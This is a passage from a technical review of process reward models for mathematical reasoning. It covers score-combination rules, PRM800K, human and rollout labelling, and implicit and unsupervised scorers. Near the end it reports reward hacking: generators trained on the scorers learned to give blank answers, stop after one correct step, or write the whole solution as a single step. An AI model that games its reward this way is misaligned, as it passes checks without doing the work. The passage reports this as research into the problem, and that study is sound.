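If the solution has no error, the last term drops out and the sum runs over all the steps. For example, if a four-step solution has scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.95, the scorer gives a probability of 0.05 to a first error at step 1, 0.095 to step 2, 0.342 to step 3 and 0.026 to step 4, which leaves 0.487 for no error. If an annotator marked step 3, the loss is −ln 0.342, or about 1.07. Training will lower r_3 and raise r_1 and r_2, but it will not change r_4, because the formula includes nothing after the first error.

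### Combining the step scores

Best-of-N selection needs one number per solution, so developers also have to choose a rule for combining the step scores. The table shows the results of applying five rules to the solution above and to a longer one with no weak step.

| Rule | Four steps: 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.95 | Eight steps of 0.90 each |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Geometric mean | 0.84 | 0.90 |
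| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The product favours short solutions, so here it ranks the four-step solution first despite the doubtful third step. The geometric mean removes the effect of length by taking the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of steps. Using the last score makes sense only if each label marks whether all the steps so far are correct. If the scorer rates each step on the assumption that the earlier ones were right, the last score does not reflect the doubt about the third step. A search that compares prefixes with different numbers of steps will also tend to favour the shorter ones if it uses the product or the minimum, because neither can rise as a solution grows.

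In practice, the choice of rule has had little effect on final accuracy. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* reports that the mean did slightly better than the minimum. The maximum did badly, as one would expect, since a single good step can give a high score to a solution whose other steps are bad. When Gadetsky and colleagues compared the last score with the product on four generators, average accuracy differed by at most one percentage point.

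The rule for combining step scores has more effect on which solution wins than on whether its answer is correct. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, took pools of 32 solutions to school and competition problems, deleted one step from one solution, rescored it and put the edited copy into the pool in place of another candidate. Deleting a step removes a factor below 1, which tends to raise a product. Across seven scorers and two sets of problems, the edit changed the winner more often under the product than under the geometric mean in all 14 combinations, by 9.6 percentage points on average. For the scorer from Qwen, a family of open models, the gap was only one or two points and might be chance. On the unedited pools, the Qwen scorer picked a correct answer to 447 of 500 school problems under either rule. On 500 competition problems, it picked 372 correct answers under the product and 369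 under the geometric mean. The two rules still picked different solutions for 121 of the school problems and 216 of the competition problems, so the choice of rule matters mainly to someone who will read the reasoning or train on it.

### Word problems: similar answers, different reasoning

DeepMind published the first thorough comparison of step feedback with outcome feedback in 2022. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. One version learned from final answers alone. It wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers repeatedly fine-tuned it on solutions that reached the right answer. Another version learned to imitate solutions written by people, which counts as process feedback because it supervises every step.

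The researchers measured final-answer error and trace error, the share of correct-answer solutions in which human annotators found at least one wrong step. At test time, each model generated 96 solutions per problem. The final answer came from a majority vote or a vote weighted by scores from an outcome reward model (ORM) or a process reward model (PRM).

| Training of the generator | Vote | Final-answer error | Trace error |
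|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement with ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement with PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With a majority vote, the two kinds of training gave almost the same final-answer error, although final answers provide only one to four tokens of supervision per question, compared with hundreds for full solutions. But their reasoning differed. In one problem, a man uses six face masks a day, and the task is to find how many he uses in two days. The model trained on final answers wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the correct answer, 12.

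The outcome reward model learned only from final answers, yet its step scores surprisingly agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. In school arithmetic, a bad step also rarely leads to the right answer, so the two kinds of label mostly coincide. They warn that this may not hold in other domains, such as those where manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction.

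The experiment is weak evidence of how much human step labels add to a scorer. The process reward model (PRM) had only 1,560 labelled solutions, or 9,856 step labels, so few that its training started from the parameters of the outcome reward model (ORM). The trace error rates are also noisy. The PRM's rate is 3.5%, but it falls to 0.5% if an error counts only when both annotators saw it and rises to 6.5% if one is enough, so its lead over the ORM's 4.4% is not meaningful. The gap between the two generators, 4.4% and 12.4%, is larger but also has wide margins of error.

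The researchers also tried using the scorer during generation to pick the best candidate after every step. In early tests, this increased final-answer error by 1–2% compared with ranking complete solutions, and they did not use it in later testing.

### PRM800K and harder mathematics

A year later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and about eighty times as many step labels. They fine-tuned their scorers from the base version of GPT-4. Their dataset, PRM800K, covers 75,000 solutions to 12,000 of the MATH competition problems. Because it includes most of the MATH test problems, they evaluated only on the 500 test problems they had held back.

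Labels are expensive, so the team chose which solutions to show annotators. They favoured "convincing" wrong answers, which are solutions that the current scorer rated highly despite their wrong final answers. The scorer must have missed at least one mistake in each of these, so labelling their steps helps correct its errors. Labelling an obviously bad solution would improve it little. The team retrained the scorer several times during collection and used each new version to choose the next batch.

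The generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each test problem. The process reward model picked a correct one for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. Its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent school science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the process model got 72.9% right, the outcome model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%. The outcome model did worse than the majority vote on the calculus, chemistry and physics exams.

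These figures do not isolate the value of step labels, because the two scorers were trained on different solutions. The outcome model's training set was about ten times larger and consisted of random samples, while PRM800K is weighted heavily towards convincing wrong answers. Because a clean comparison would have needed far more human labelling, the team used the large process reward model in place of human annotators. They trained small scorers on identical solutions with three kinds of label: the large scorer's label for each step, its single label for the whole solution, or a check of the final answer. Step labels produced clearly better scorers at every dataset size. The large scorer's whole-solution labels also worked better than the final-answer check, because the large scorer could reject solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

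The large scorer also stood in for human labelers in a test of whether choosing solutions carefully reduces the number of labels needed. A small scorer rated 1,000 solutions per problem. Of the solutions chosen for training, 80% were the most convincing ones with wrong answers, and 20% were the most convincing of the rest. Random selection needed about 2.6 times as many labels to reach the same performance. Retraining the small scorer during selection was unstable and brought no gain, although the team had used a similar loop to build PRM800K. Because the labels in both experiments came from the large scorer, the results are evidence about human labels only to the extent that it judged steps as people would.

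Step labels helped here but hardly at all in 2022. The team lists its stronger base model, larger supply of labels and harder problems as the differences, but the data can't separate their effects.

The advantage in selection has not always carried over to newer generators. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* reports on a 7-billion-parameter scorer, trained on PRM800K, that chose among eight solutions from a specialised mathematics model. It averaged 64.9% over seven tests, below the 66.2% of a majority vote. A perfect selector would have reached 74.7%. This does not contradict the earlier result, because the scorer was much smaller than OpenAI's and had eight solutions to choose from instead of 1,860, but it shows that good step labels are not enough to beat a vote.

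The human labels were more useful for finding mistakes. On *ProcessBench*, the benchmark for locating first errors, the same scorer reached an F1 of 56.5, while a scorer trained on labels from a 72-billion-parameter language model reached 46.5 with more than three times as many examples. F1 here is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one for finding the first error in flawed solutions and one for accepting correct solutions. The two scorers were also trained on different solutions, so some of the gap may come from OpenAI's choice of solutions with convincing mistakes.

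### What human labels cost, and where they run out

Labeling steps takes careful annotators, even for grade-school problems. Uesato and colleagues screened 91 candidates by asking each to find the first major mistake in four solutions. Three of the researchers had already agreed on the answers, and candidates had to get three of the four right. Only 21 passed. The researchers later discarded the labels from four of those 21 because they conflicted too often with other annotators' labels, which removed 21% of the training data.

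The remaining annotators agreed on the first error 92% of the time in the training solutions. The evaluation solutions all had correct final answers, and annotators only had to judge whether the whole trace was sound. They agreed 87% of the time, but most of these traces were sound, so annotators guessing at the same rates would have agreed about 80% of the time. Cohen's κ, which corrects for this chance agreement, was 0.34. Human labels are therefore least reliable when bad reasoning leads to a right answer, which is also when checking the final answer can't catch the error.

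For harder material, the main expense is experts' time. Annotators for *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, took about ten minutes per entry in a pilot. At that rate, PRM800K's 75,000 solutions would take 12,500 hours. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of frontier mathematics, took over 500 hours from annotators, most of whom had advanced graduate training. Each solution went through an initial annotation and three rounds of review. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that labelling long traces costs even more in law and medicine, which is why developers in those fields often have a language model do the labelling. The model's mistakes then enter the training data. In the same paper's experiments, scorers that judge in a single pass were highly sensitive to the noise introduced by flipping some of PRM800K's labels at random.

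One way to save money is to ask annotators only when automatic signals are uncertain, as in a system described in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). But this does not help when the annotators can't judge the step either. The *Hard2Verify* experts had official solutions, and the 2022 annotators had a reference solution even for school arithmetic. An open problem has no reference solution, and a model working on one may write a step that nobody available can assess. Uesato and colleagues recognised this limit and concluded that process feedback would have to come with ways of improving human understanding, such as recruiting experts, training annotators or giving them AI assistance.

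### A scorer trained without labels

Gadetsky and colleagues relied on neither annotators nor final answers. They took the solutions in PRM800K without the labels and used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model, to work out where the first errors probably were.

Their method inserts "+" after each step up to a proposed error and "−" after the error itself, then reads off the probability that the language model gives to each of these marks. The probabilities cover only the two marks, so they add up to 1. The score for a first error at step j is

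S(j) = log p_1(+) + … + log p_(j−1)(+) + log p_j(−)

For a solution with no error, the score is the sum of all the log p(+) terms. This is the earlier training formula with its sign reversed and an untrained model's probabilities in place of the scorer's. The researchers' baseline is to stop here and pick the position with the highest score.

The improvement comes from scoring about 13 solutions together. The method joins the marked solutions into one long text, so the marks on earlier solutions act as worked examples for later ones. If the early marks follow a consistent and sensible standard, the model gives higher probabilities to sensible marks later in the text, which raises the average score for the batch.

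Unfortunately, the score also rises when the marks are merely easy to predict. If every step of every solution has a "+", the model soon expects another "+". The same happens if every solution has a "−" after its first step. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty when too many solutions fall into these two extremes. Each solution gets a weight of 1 + log √(T + 1), where T is its number of steps, so longer solutions count for somewhat more. If W is the total weight of the batch and C the weight of the solutions at either extreme, the penalty, before division by the number of solutions, is

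max(0, C − 0.75 × W)

The penalty applies only when the extremes hold more than three quarters of the weight. Changing this threshold made no significant difference in the reported tests. The penalty still relies on an assumption about the data, because a batch of mostly correct solutions would trigger it even with perfect labels. PRM800K suits the method because OpenAI filled it with wrong answers, which it chose using human labels and known final answers. The new scorer is not given any labels, but human labels helped determine its training data.

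The scorer is the same language model with a small set of extra trainable parameters. During training, it guesses where the first error is in each solution in the batch, and the joint score of these guesses is its reward. A further term rewards it for keeping its guesses spread out. When this term was too weak, the scorer settled on near-certain guesses within 400 updates, and when the term was too strong, the guesses stayed almost random. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight processors, compared with 4.25 hours for a scorer trained on the human labels. Once trained, it evaluates each solution separately, like any other process reward model.

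On *ProcessBench* it beat the untrained baseline on all four sets of problems, listed here from easiest to hardest.

| Problems | F1, untrained model | F1, trained scorer | First errors found by scorer | Sound solutions passed by scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.8 | 58.3 | 44% | 89% |
| MATH | 42.8 | 52.6 | 41% | 72% |
| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 | 35% | 55% |
| Omni-MATH | 26.6 | 39.8 | 34% | 48% |

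The gains were largest on the hard problems, but the scorer still made the most errors there. On Omni-MATH it found a third of the first errors and wrongly flagged more than half of the sound solutions. A system that stopped the generator whenever this scorer flagged a mistake would discard many sound solutions. The scorer's average F1 of about 48 is also below the 56.5 of the scorer trained on human labels in the *Lessons* study, though that one started from a model specialised in mathematics.

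Gadetsky and colleagues argue that a scorer can be useful without locating errors precisely. Their scorer averaged 60.1% over three tests when choosing among eight solutions from a strong mathematics model, compared with 60.0% for a scorer trained from the same starting model on the human labels. But eight other supervised scorers all fell between 60.0% and 60.8%, so this test barely separates good scorers from mediocre ones. The gains with weak generators are more convincing. Llama-3.2-1B rose from 14.6% with one attempt to 31.7% with 256 attempts. Running several separate beam searches guided by the scorer beat a majority vote by 6.9 points for this model and by 4.4 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. With larger generators, the same search made results worse.

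The researchers used reinforcement learning to train three Qwen2.5 generators, with a method that treats the lowest step score, roughly, as the value of the whole response. For the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, average accuracy over three tests was 47.3% with the unsupervised scorer as the only reward and 43.2% with a check of the final answer as the reward instead. For the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the figures were 54.3% and 52.6%. Both generators completed training without reward hacking, which means learning to raise the score without improving the work. With the scorer trained on human labels as the reward, the smaller generator collapsed after several hundred updates and the larger one after fewer than 50.

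The third generator, a general 7-billion-parameter model, learned to exploit both scorers. With the human-labelled scorer, it began after about 30 updates to return blank or nearly blank responses, which scored around 0.65. With the unsupervised scorer, it began at about update 100 to write a single correct opening step and stop. When asked to find c in the equation of a parabola through two points, it wrote only that it would start by using the two points, and scored 0.98. The scorer rated that step correctly, but the response's score was the minimum of its step scores, so stopping after one good step left no later step that could lower it.

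To find out why the two scorers failed differently, the researchers trained another by the ordinary supervised method, but on labels from the unsupervised scorer. The blank responses disappeared, which suggests that the labels, not the training method, had caused them. However, the generator now wrote its entire solution as one long step, which left only one score to maximise.

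## Step labels computed from final answers

Most mathematics problems in training sets come with a known answer, so a program can check a model's answer with very little computation. Since 2023, researchers have used this check to label individual steps without human annotators. Some methods complete each partial solution several times and count how many completions reach the right answer. Others train a scorer on the outcomes of whole solutions, so the scorer has to learn during training which steps were responsible.

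### Counting successful completions

Researchers call the counting method Monte Carlo estimation, the general name for estimating a quantity by random sampling. To label a step, they cut the solution off after that step and give the prefix to a language model, called the completer, which samples N rollouts. If K of these reach the known answer, K/N estimates the prefix's success probability, q. The label can be soft, meaning K/N itself, or hard, meaning 1 if at least one rollout succeeded and 0 otherwise. Labeling a ten-step solution with eight rollouts per step takes 80 rollouts.

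In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for most later work. They sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of several small models, removed duplicates, and had a 7-billion-parameter model complete every prefix eight times. This produced labels for about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K's grade-school problems and 270,000 solutions to MATH's competition problems. They trained a scorer on the hard labels and used it to choose among 256 solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The scorer picked a correct solution for 44.5% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for a majority vote.

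On MATH, the scorer also beat one trained on the human labels of PRM800K. That comparison favours the computed labels, because there were four times as many and they covered solutions by models similar to the one under test, while the solutions in PRM800K came from GPT-4.

To check the labels, the team marked 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer matched these marks 86% of the time with four rollouts per step, and less often with more rollouts. The labels in the dataset are probably worse, because they came from a much smaller completer and more than half of them concern harder problems. In another test, the labels were much worse when the completer had not been trained on the questions.

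### Sampling noise

With few rollouts, the labels are noisy. If q is 0.5 and N is 8, the standard deviation of K/N is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 8), or about 0.18. Roughly one time in seven, two or fewer of the eight rollouts will succeed, giving an estimate of 0.25 or lower. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many rollouts.

A hard label marks a prefix good if at least one of N rollouts succeeds, which has probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. If the completer succeeds from a prefix one time in ten, the prefix will be labeled good 57% of the time with eight rollouts and 99.9% of the time with 64. This explains why the labels in *Math-Shepherd* got worse as N grew. A prefix with no mistakes can also have a q of 0.1 if the problem is hard, and with eight rollouts it will be wrongly labeled bad 43% of the time.

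### Searching for the first error

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced the number of rollouts by looking only for the first error. Their algorithm, OmegaPRM, takes a solution with a wrong answer and runs eight rollouts from its midpoint. If any succeed, it treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. If none do, it searches the first half. In their example, a quarter of the rollouts succeed after step 4 and half succeed after step 6, but none succeed after step 7, so the algorithm marks step 7 as the first error. For a solution in 16 pieces, this binary search tests about 4 positions instead of 16 and needs about 32 rollouts instead of 128.

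OmegaPRM also saves its rollouts in a tree and later searches some of them for errors. It favours rollouts that reached a wrong answer from a prefix with a high success rate, since these contain mistakes that the model could have avoided. With the same computation, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels, while testing every step produced 200,000. Binary search alone would make labelling only about four times as efficient, so most of this 75-fold gain presumably comes from reusing rollouts.

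The paper's main result is a rise in Gemini Pro's accuracy on MATH-500 from 51% to 69.4%. Most of that gain comes from sampling 64 solutions, since a plain majority vote among them reached 67.2%. Weighting the votes by a scorer trained on PRM800K gave 67.6%.

Binary search is also sensitive to noise, because the result of each test determines where it looks next. If a correct first half has a q of 0.1, all eight rollouts fail 43% of the time, and the algorithm then searches that half for an error that isn't there. Luo and colleagues reduced this risk by removing questions that were too hard or too easy for the model.

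### Errors that more rollouts do not remove

Researchers could measure q exactly and still not know whether a step was correct. In the remainder problem used earlier, the success probability was 0.80 after the step with the faulty division and 0.10 after the correct 48-digit expansion. With eight rollouts, the faulty step would nearly always get a good hard label, and the correct one would get a bad label 43% of the time.

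A stronger completer tends to make more wrong steps look correct, because it recovers from them, and fewer correct steps look wrong. A weaker completer tends to do the opposite, because it fails more often even from correct steps. A completer can also succeed by luck. On a multiple-choice question with four options, one that guesses at random has a 90% chance of reaching the right answer at least once in eight attempts, whatever the prefix contains.

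*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) proposes dividing a prefix's success rate by the success rate from the bare question, then setting a threshold by comparison with human labels. This adjusts for hard problems, where even good prefixes have low success rates, but does not help with errors that the completer repairs. In the remainder problem, where q starts at 0.60, the faulty step would get a ratio of 1.33 and the correct expansion 0.17. *SCAN* (2025) treats the labels as noisy and tries to clean them before training.

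Steps can also be labelled without rollouts. Lee and colleagues proposed measuring how a step changes the probability of the correct answer relative to wrong ones. This method needed 98% fewer generated tokens than labelling with eight rollouts. A scorer trained on these labels reached an average F1 of 34.6 on *ProcessBench*, compared with 27.7 for one trained on K/N. When the measure left out the wrong answers, the scorer separated correct from incorrect steps worse than chance.

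### Rollouts compared with human and model labels

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, from the Qwen team at Alibaba, contains the most informative test of rollout labels. The team labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once with rollouts and once by asking a 72-billion-parameter language model to judge each step. It trained a scorer on each set of labels, and one each on the *Math-Shepherd* data and PRM800K. The table gives the four scorers' F1 on *ProcessBench*, with the easiest problems on the left.

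| Source of labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (*Math-Shepherd*) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

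The Qwen team's rollout labels gave the best result on grade-school problems but poor results on olympiad problems. On Omni-MATH, the scorer trained on them found 12% of the first errors and accepted only 54% of the correct solutions. The scorer trained on the judge's labels found 22% and accepted 95%. One possible explanation is that the completer often failed from correct prefixes of hard problems, which would train the scorer to score correct steps too low.

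When the scorers chose among eight finished solutions, the order was reversed. Average accuracy was 65.9% with the team's rollout labels, 65.3% with the judge's labels and 64.9% with human labels, and none of them beat a majority vote. The Qwen team argues that this happened because generators often reach correct answers through flawed steps, so missing those flaws doesn't lower a scorer's result on a test that counts only answers. Many existing scorers also tended to give their lowest step score to the step that stated the final answer, which suggests that they were largely scoring the answer.

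The team then combined the rollouts and the judge in a consensus filter, which keeps a solution only if both methods place the first error at the same step. About 40% of the solutions passed. A scorer trained on those solutions located errors far better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The filter made training more efficient, but this comparison gives no evidence that the rollouts made the judge's labels more accurate.

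Filtering also affects the choice between soft and hard labels, on which earlier results disagreed. Wang and colleagues found little difference, while Luo and colleagues' scorer classified 70.1% of steps correctly with soft labels and 63.3% with hard ones. The Qwen team found no clear difference on 3 million unfiltered samples, but hard labels were much better after filtering had halved the data. The team thinks noise had hidden the difference in the unfiltered data. Soft labels may also do worse after filtering because they still reflect how hard the problem is for the completer, even when the judge has confirmed the step is correct.

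### A score that comes with its own reliability

If 12 of 16 rollouts succeed, q is probably near 0.75, but ordinary training treats it as exactly 0.75. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, trained a scorer called BetaPRM on the counts instead. For each prefix, it outputs a predicted success probability, μ, and a separate reliability, κ. The value of μ comes from how strongly the model favours "Yes" over "No" at the marker after the step. A small additional layer computes κ from the model's hidden state at the same marker.

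Together, μ and κ define a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each value of q between 0 and 1 is. Its two parameters are a = μκ and b = (1 − μ)κ. One can think of κ as a number of earlier observations. With μ = 0.75 and κ = 40, the scorer is about as sure as someone who has already seen 30 successes and 10 failures. If q follows this distribution and each rollout succeeds with probability q, the probability of K successes in N rollouts is

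P(K) = C(N, K) × B(K + a, N − K + b) / B(a, b)

C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose which K rollouts succeed, and B is the Beta function, a standard integral that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Beta-Binomial distribution. The training loss is −log P(K), averaged over prefixes. The table shows the loss for four possible predictions when 12 of 16 rollouts succeeded.

| Predicted μ | Reliability κ | Probability of 12 in 16 | Loss |
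|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.190 | 1.66 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.094 | 2.37 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.015 | 4.17 |
| 0.25 | 40 | 0.0004 | 7.81 |

A high reliability κ lowers the loss when the prediction μ is right and raises it sharply when μ is wrong. A scorer that can't tell how promising a prefix is therefore does best to report a low κ. Li and colleagues added a second term, proportional to |μ − K/N| × κ, which penalises a high κ when μ differs from the observed ratio K/N. This term adjusts κ but cannot pull μ towards that noisy ratio. Leaving it out lowered average accuracy from 36.7% to 35.6% in a test of choosing among 16 solutions.

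The experiments used problems with images and a dataset that records 16 rollouts per prefix. The researchers trained BetaPRM and a standard scorer from each of four base models, then had both choose among the same 16 solutions per problem. To rank solutions, BetaPRM averages μ over the steps and subtracts a penalty for the share of steps with high uncertainty. The uncertainty of a step is the standard deviation of its Beta distribution:

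σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

BetaPRM was 1.3 to 3.4 points more accurate than the standard scorer, depending on the base model. It was no better overall at detecting wrong steps; both had F1 scores of 61–63. That is unsurprising, because κ reflects how well the scorer can predict success, and the training data don't directly show whether steps are correct. If the generator reliably repairs a kind of error, a step containing it can get both a high μ and a high κ.

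### Stopping early and resuming from a doubtful step

Best-of-16 normally generates 16 solutions even when one of the first few is clearly the best. Li and colleagues used BetaPRM's reliability to spend this budget more selectively, in a procedure they call adaptive computation allocation. It begins with a small batch of solutions. Each solution gets a score S, the average of μ − λσ over its steps, and an uncertainty U, the average of σ. Generation stops if the best solution stays ahead of every other one after allowing for uncertainty:

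S(best) − c × U(best) > S(other) + c × U(other)

The constants λ and c set the weight given to uncertainty. For example, suppose c = 1 and the best solution has a score of 0.80 and an uncertainty of 0.03, so its lower limit is 0.77. If its only rival has a score of 0.70 and an uncertainty of 0.04, the rival's upper limit is 0.74, and generation stops. If the rival's uncertainty is 0.10, its upper limit is 0.80, and generation continues.

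The procedure then returns to the rival with the highest upper limit and looks for the earliest step where μ minus a multiple of σ falls below a threshold. If there is no such step, it picks the step with the largest σ. It keeps the text before that step, discards the rest and samples new continuations, then repeats the stopping test. It generates at most 16 solutions.

Compared with ordinary best-of-16, this saved 17–34% of the generated tokens and slightly raised accuracy on all four benchmarks for both base models tested. With one model, accuracy on MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams, rose from 44.5% to 45.6% with a third fewer tokens. Without early stopping, accuracy was never higher than with ordinary best-of-16 and was usually lower, probably because each additional solution was another one that an imperfect scorer could wrongly rank highest.

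The same procedure worked less well with a standard scorer, whose uncertainty the researchers approximated as √(μ(1 − μ)). On MathVision, another set of visual problems, the standard scorer reached 22.4% with 1.23 million tokens, while BetaPRM reached 26.0% with 0.97 million. BetaPRM also led by about four points in ordinary best-of-16, so some of this gap comes from its being the better scorer.

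### Step scores from an outcome reward model

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, estimated that labelling steps with rollouts, as in *Math-Shepherd*, takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an outcome reward model. One way to avoid this computation is to label every prefix by whether the solution it came from reached the correct final answer, so that each solution serves as a single rollout for all its prefixes. OVM, an early scorer described in *FreePRM* (2025), learned the value of unfinished solutions in this way.

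Yuan and colleagues derived step scores without training on prefixes at all. Their method uses two language models, a trainable one, π, and a frozen reference model, π_ref. The reward for a complete solution y is

r(y) = β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The constant β sets the scale of this reward. Training raises the reward for solutions with correct answers and lowers it for the others. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm makes the reward a sum with one term per token. The sum of the terms up to step t is the prefix's score, R_t, and the sum of the terms within a step is that step's reward. Yuan and colleagues call the result an implicit process reward model.

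They prove that the prefix score is a kind of average over all the ways the reference model might complete the solution:

R_t = β × log E[exp(r(y) / β)]

This holds because r(y) is the sum of R_t, the part up to step t, and a part for the later steps. Dividing the later part by β and taking the exponential gives the ratio of π's probability for the continuation to π_ref's. Averaging that ratio over continuations from π_ref gives the sum of π's probabilities for every possible continuation, which is 1, so only R_t is left.

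As β increases, R_t moves from the reward of the best possible completion, which corresponds to hard labels, toward the ordinary mean, which corresponds to soft labels. Yuan and colleagues regard this range as an advantage, because hard labels are too optimistic and soft ones too pessimistic when the completer is weak. But a small β can give very different prefixes similar scores. With β = 0.05, the value in their experiments, a prefix would score 0.97 if half of its completions had a reward of 1 and the rest 0, and 0.88 if only a tenth had a reward of 1.

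The method works well for choosing among finished solutions. Yuan and colleagues trained scorers on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each. The scorers beat the team's reimplementation of *Math-Shepherd* on MATH-500, averaged over three generators. Adding step labels from rollouts did not improve the results further.

### Why implicit scores locate errors poorly

The proof connects the prefix score to the model's own rewards for the completions. If those rewards were right for every possible completion, the prefix scores would be right too. But the rewards may be wrong, because training uses only a few solutions per problem and adjusts only the total for each. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that many ways of dividing the total among the tokens fit the data equally well. A wrong solution's low total could come from the faulty step, small deductions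 throughout, or a formatting habit common in wrong solutions.

Two experiments support this. In Gao and colleagues' tests with the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the implicit scorer had an average F1 of only 25.4 on *ProcessBench*. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) used several scorers to guide beam search on MATH-500, with a sampling budget of 100. For a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, accuracy was 47.5% with implicit rewards and 58.1% with an outcome reward model. When the same kinds of scorer chose among 128 finished solutions from a 3-billion-parameter generator, accuracy was higher with implicit rewards (53.0%) than with an outcome reward model (49.2%).

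### Training on prefixes and suspicious steps

Gao and colleagues kept the log-ratio but trained it on every prefix instead of only on the full solution. They divided each prefix's score by its number of tokens, to stop it growing with length, and trained it to predict whether the solution ended correctly. This raised the F1 on *ProcessBench* from 25.4 to 39.1, but accuracy in best-of-N selection rose only from 26.3% to 28.1%. The score still estimates the probability of success, so an error that the generator usually repairs will barely lower it. That probability also changes whenever the generator does, so Gao and colleagues retrained the scorer on recent solutions during reinforcement learning.

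Zhang and colleagues instead have the scorer estimate h_t, the probability that step t is the first to make a correct answer unreachable, given that no earlier step has. The probability that the solution is still on course after step t is then

S_t = (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_t)

Lightman and colleagues scored solutions with the same kind of product, but here the training loss also uses the final answer. If the answer is correct, training raises S at the last step. If it is wrong, training lowers S and raises the probability that the first error is at the labelled step. Beam search with these conditional rewards reached 63.0% in the test where implicit rewards reached 47.5%.

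However, the method depends on labelled first errors, which come from the *Math-Shepherd* rollouts. Zhang and colleagues measured this dependence by withholding some of the labels.

| Share of first-error labels used | Best of 8 | Best of 32 | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.0% | 41.6% | 38.2% |
| 10% | 52.4% | 50.6% | 47.6% |
| 100% | 53.0% | 56.6% | 56.6% |

Without the labels, the scorer's choices got worse as it had more solutions to choose from, which suggests that it gave its highest scores to convincing mistakes. Using a tenth of the labels recovered most of the loss with 8 solutions, but only about half with 128.

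Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, train a scorer without step labels. They start from the principle that a solution is wrong if any of its prefixes contains an error. The scorer gives each prefix a probability of containing an error, and training combines these probabilities into one prediction for the whole solution. Taking the maximum would match the principle exactly, but in their tests a scorer trained this way learned to judge only the last prefix, which is the whole solution, and gave meaningless probabilities to the others.

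They therefore use a weighted average that gives more weight to prefixes with higher predicted error probabilities. The weight of prefix t is proportional to exp(p_t/τ), where p_t is its error probability and τ is a constant. Suppose the four prefixes of a solution have error probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.80. The combined prediction is 0.52 with τ = 1 and 0.77 with τ = 0.1, while the plain mean is 0.41 and the maximum is 0.80. If the final answer is wrong, training raises the last two probabilities most, but every prefix keeps some weight. Correct openings also appear in solutions with correct answers, and training on those solutions lowers the openings' error probabilities again.

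Jia and colleagues call this learnable credit assignment. They compared it with other methods on *ProcessBench*, using the same 7-billion-parameter base model for all. One of the other methods, PQM, trains the scorer to rank steps by value and needs an estimate of where the first error is.

| Training method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rollout labels (*Math-Shepherd*) | 59.2 | 31.1 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 27.8 |
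| Cleaned rollout labels (*SCAN*) | 60.6 | 33.9 | 15.0 | 6.8 | 29.1 |
| Soft rollout labels (OmegaPRM) | 44.8 | 37.1 | 22.9 | 18.4 | 30.8 |
| Implicit rewards | 45.2 | 36.3 | 23.5 | 25.1 | 32.5 |
| Ranking of steps (PQM) | 55.7 | 43.9 | 28.5 | 24.5 | 38.1 |
| Learnable credit assignment | 65.7 | 48.7 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 40.2 |

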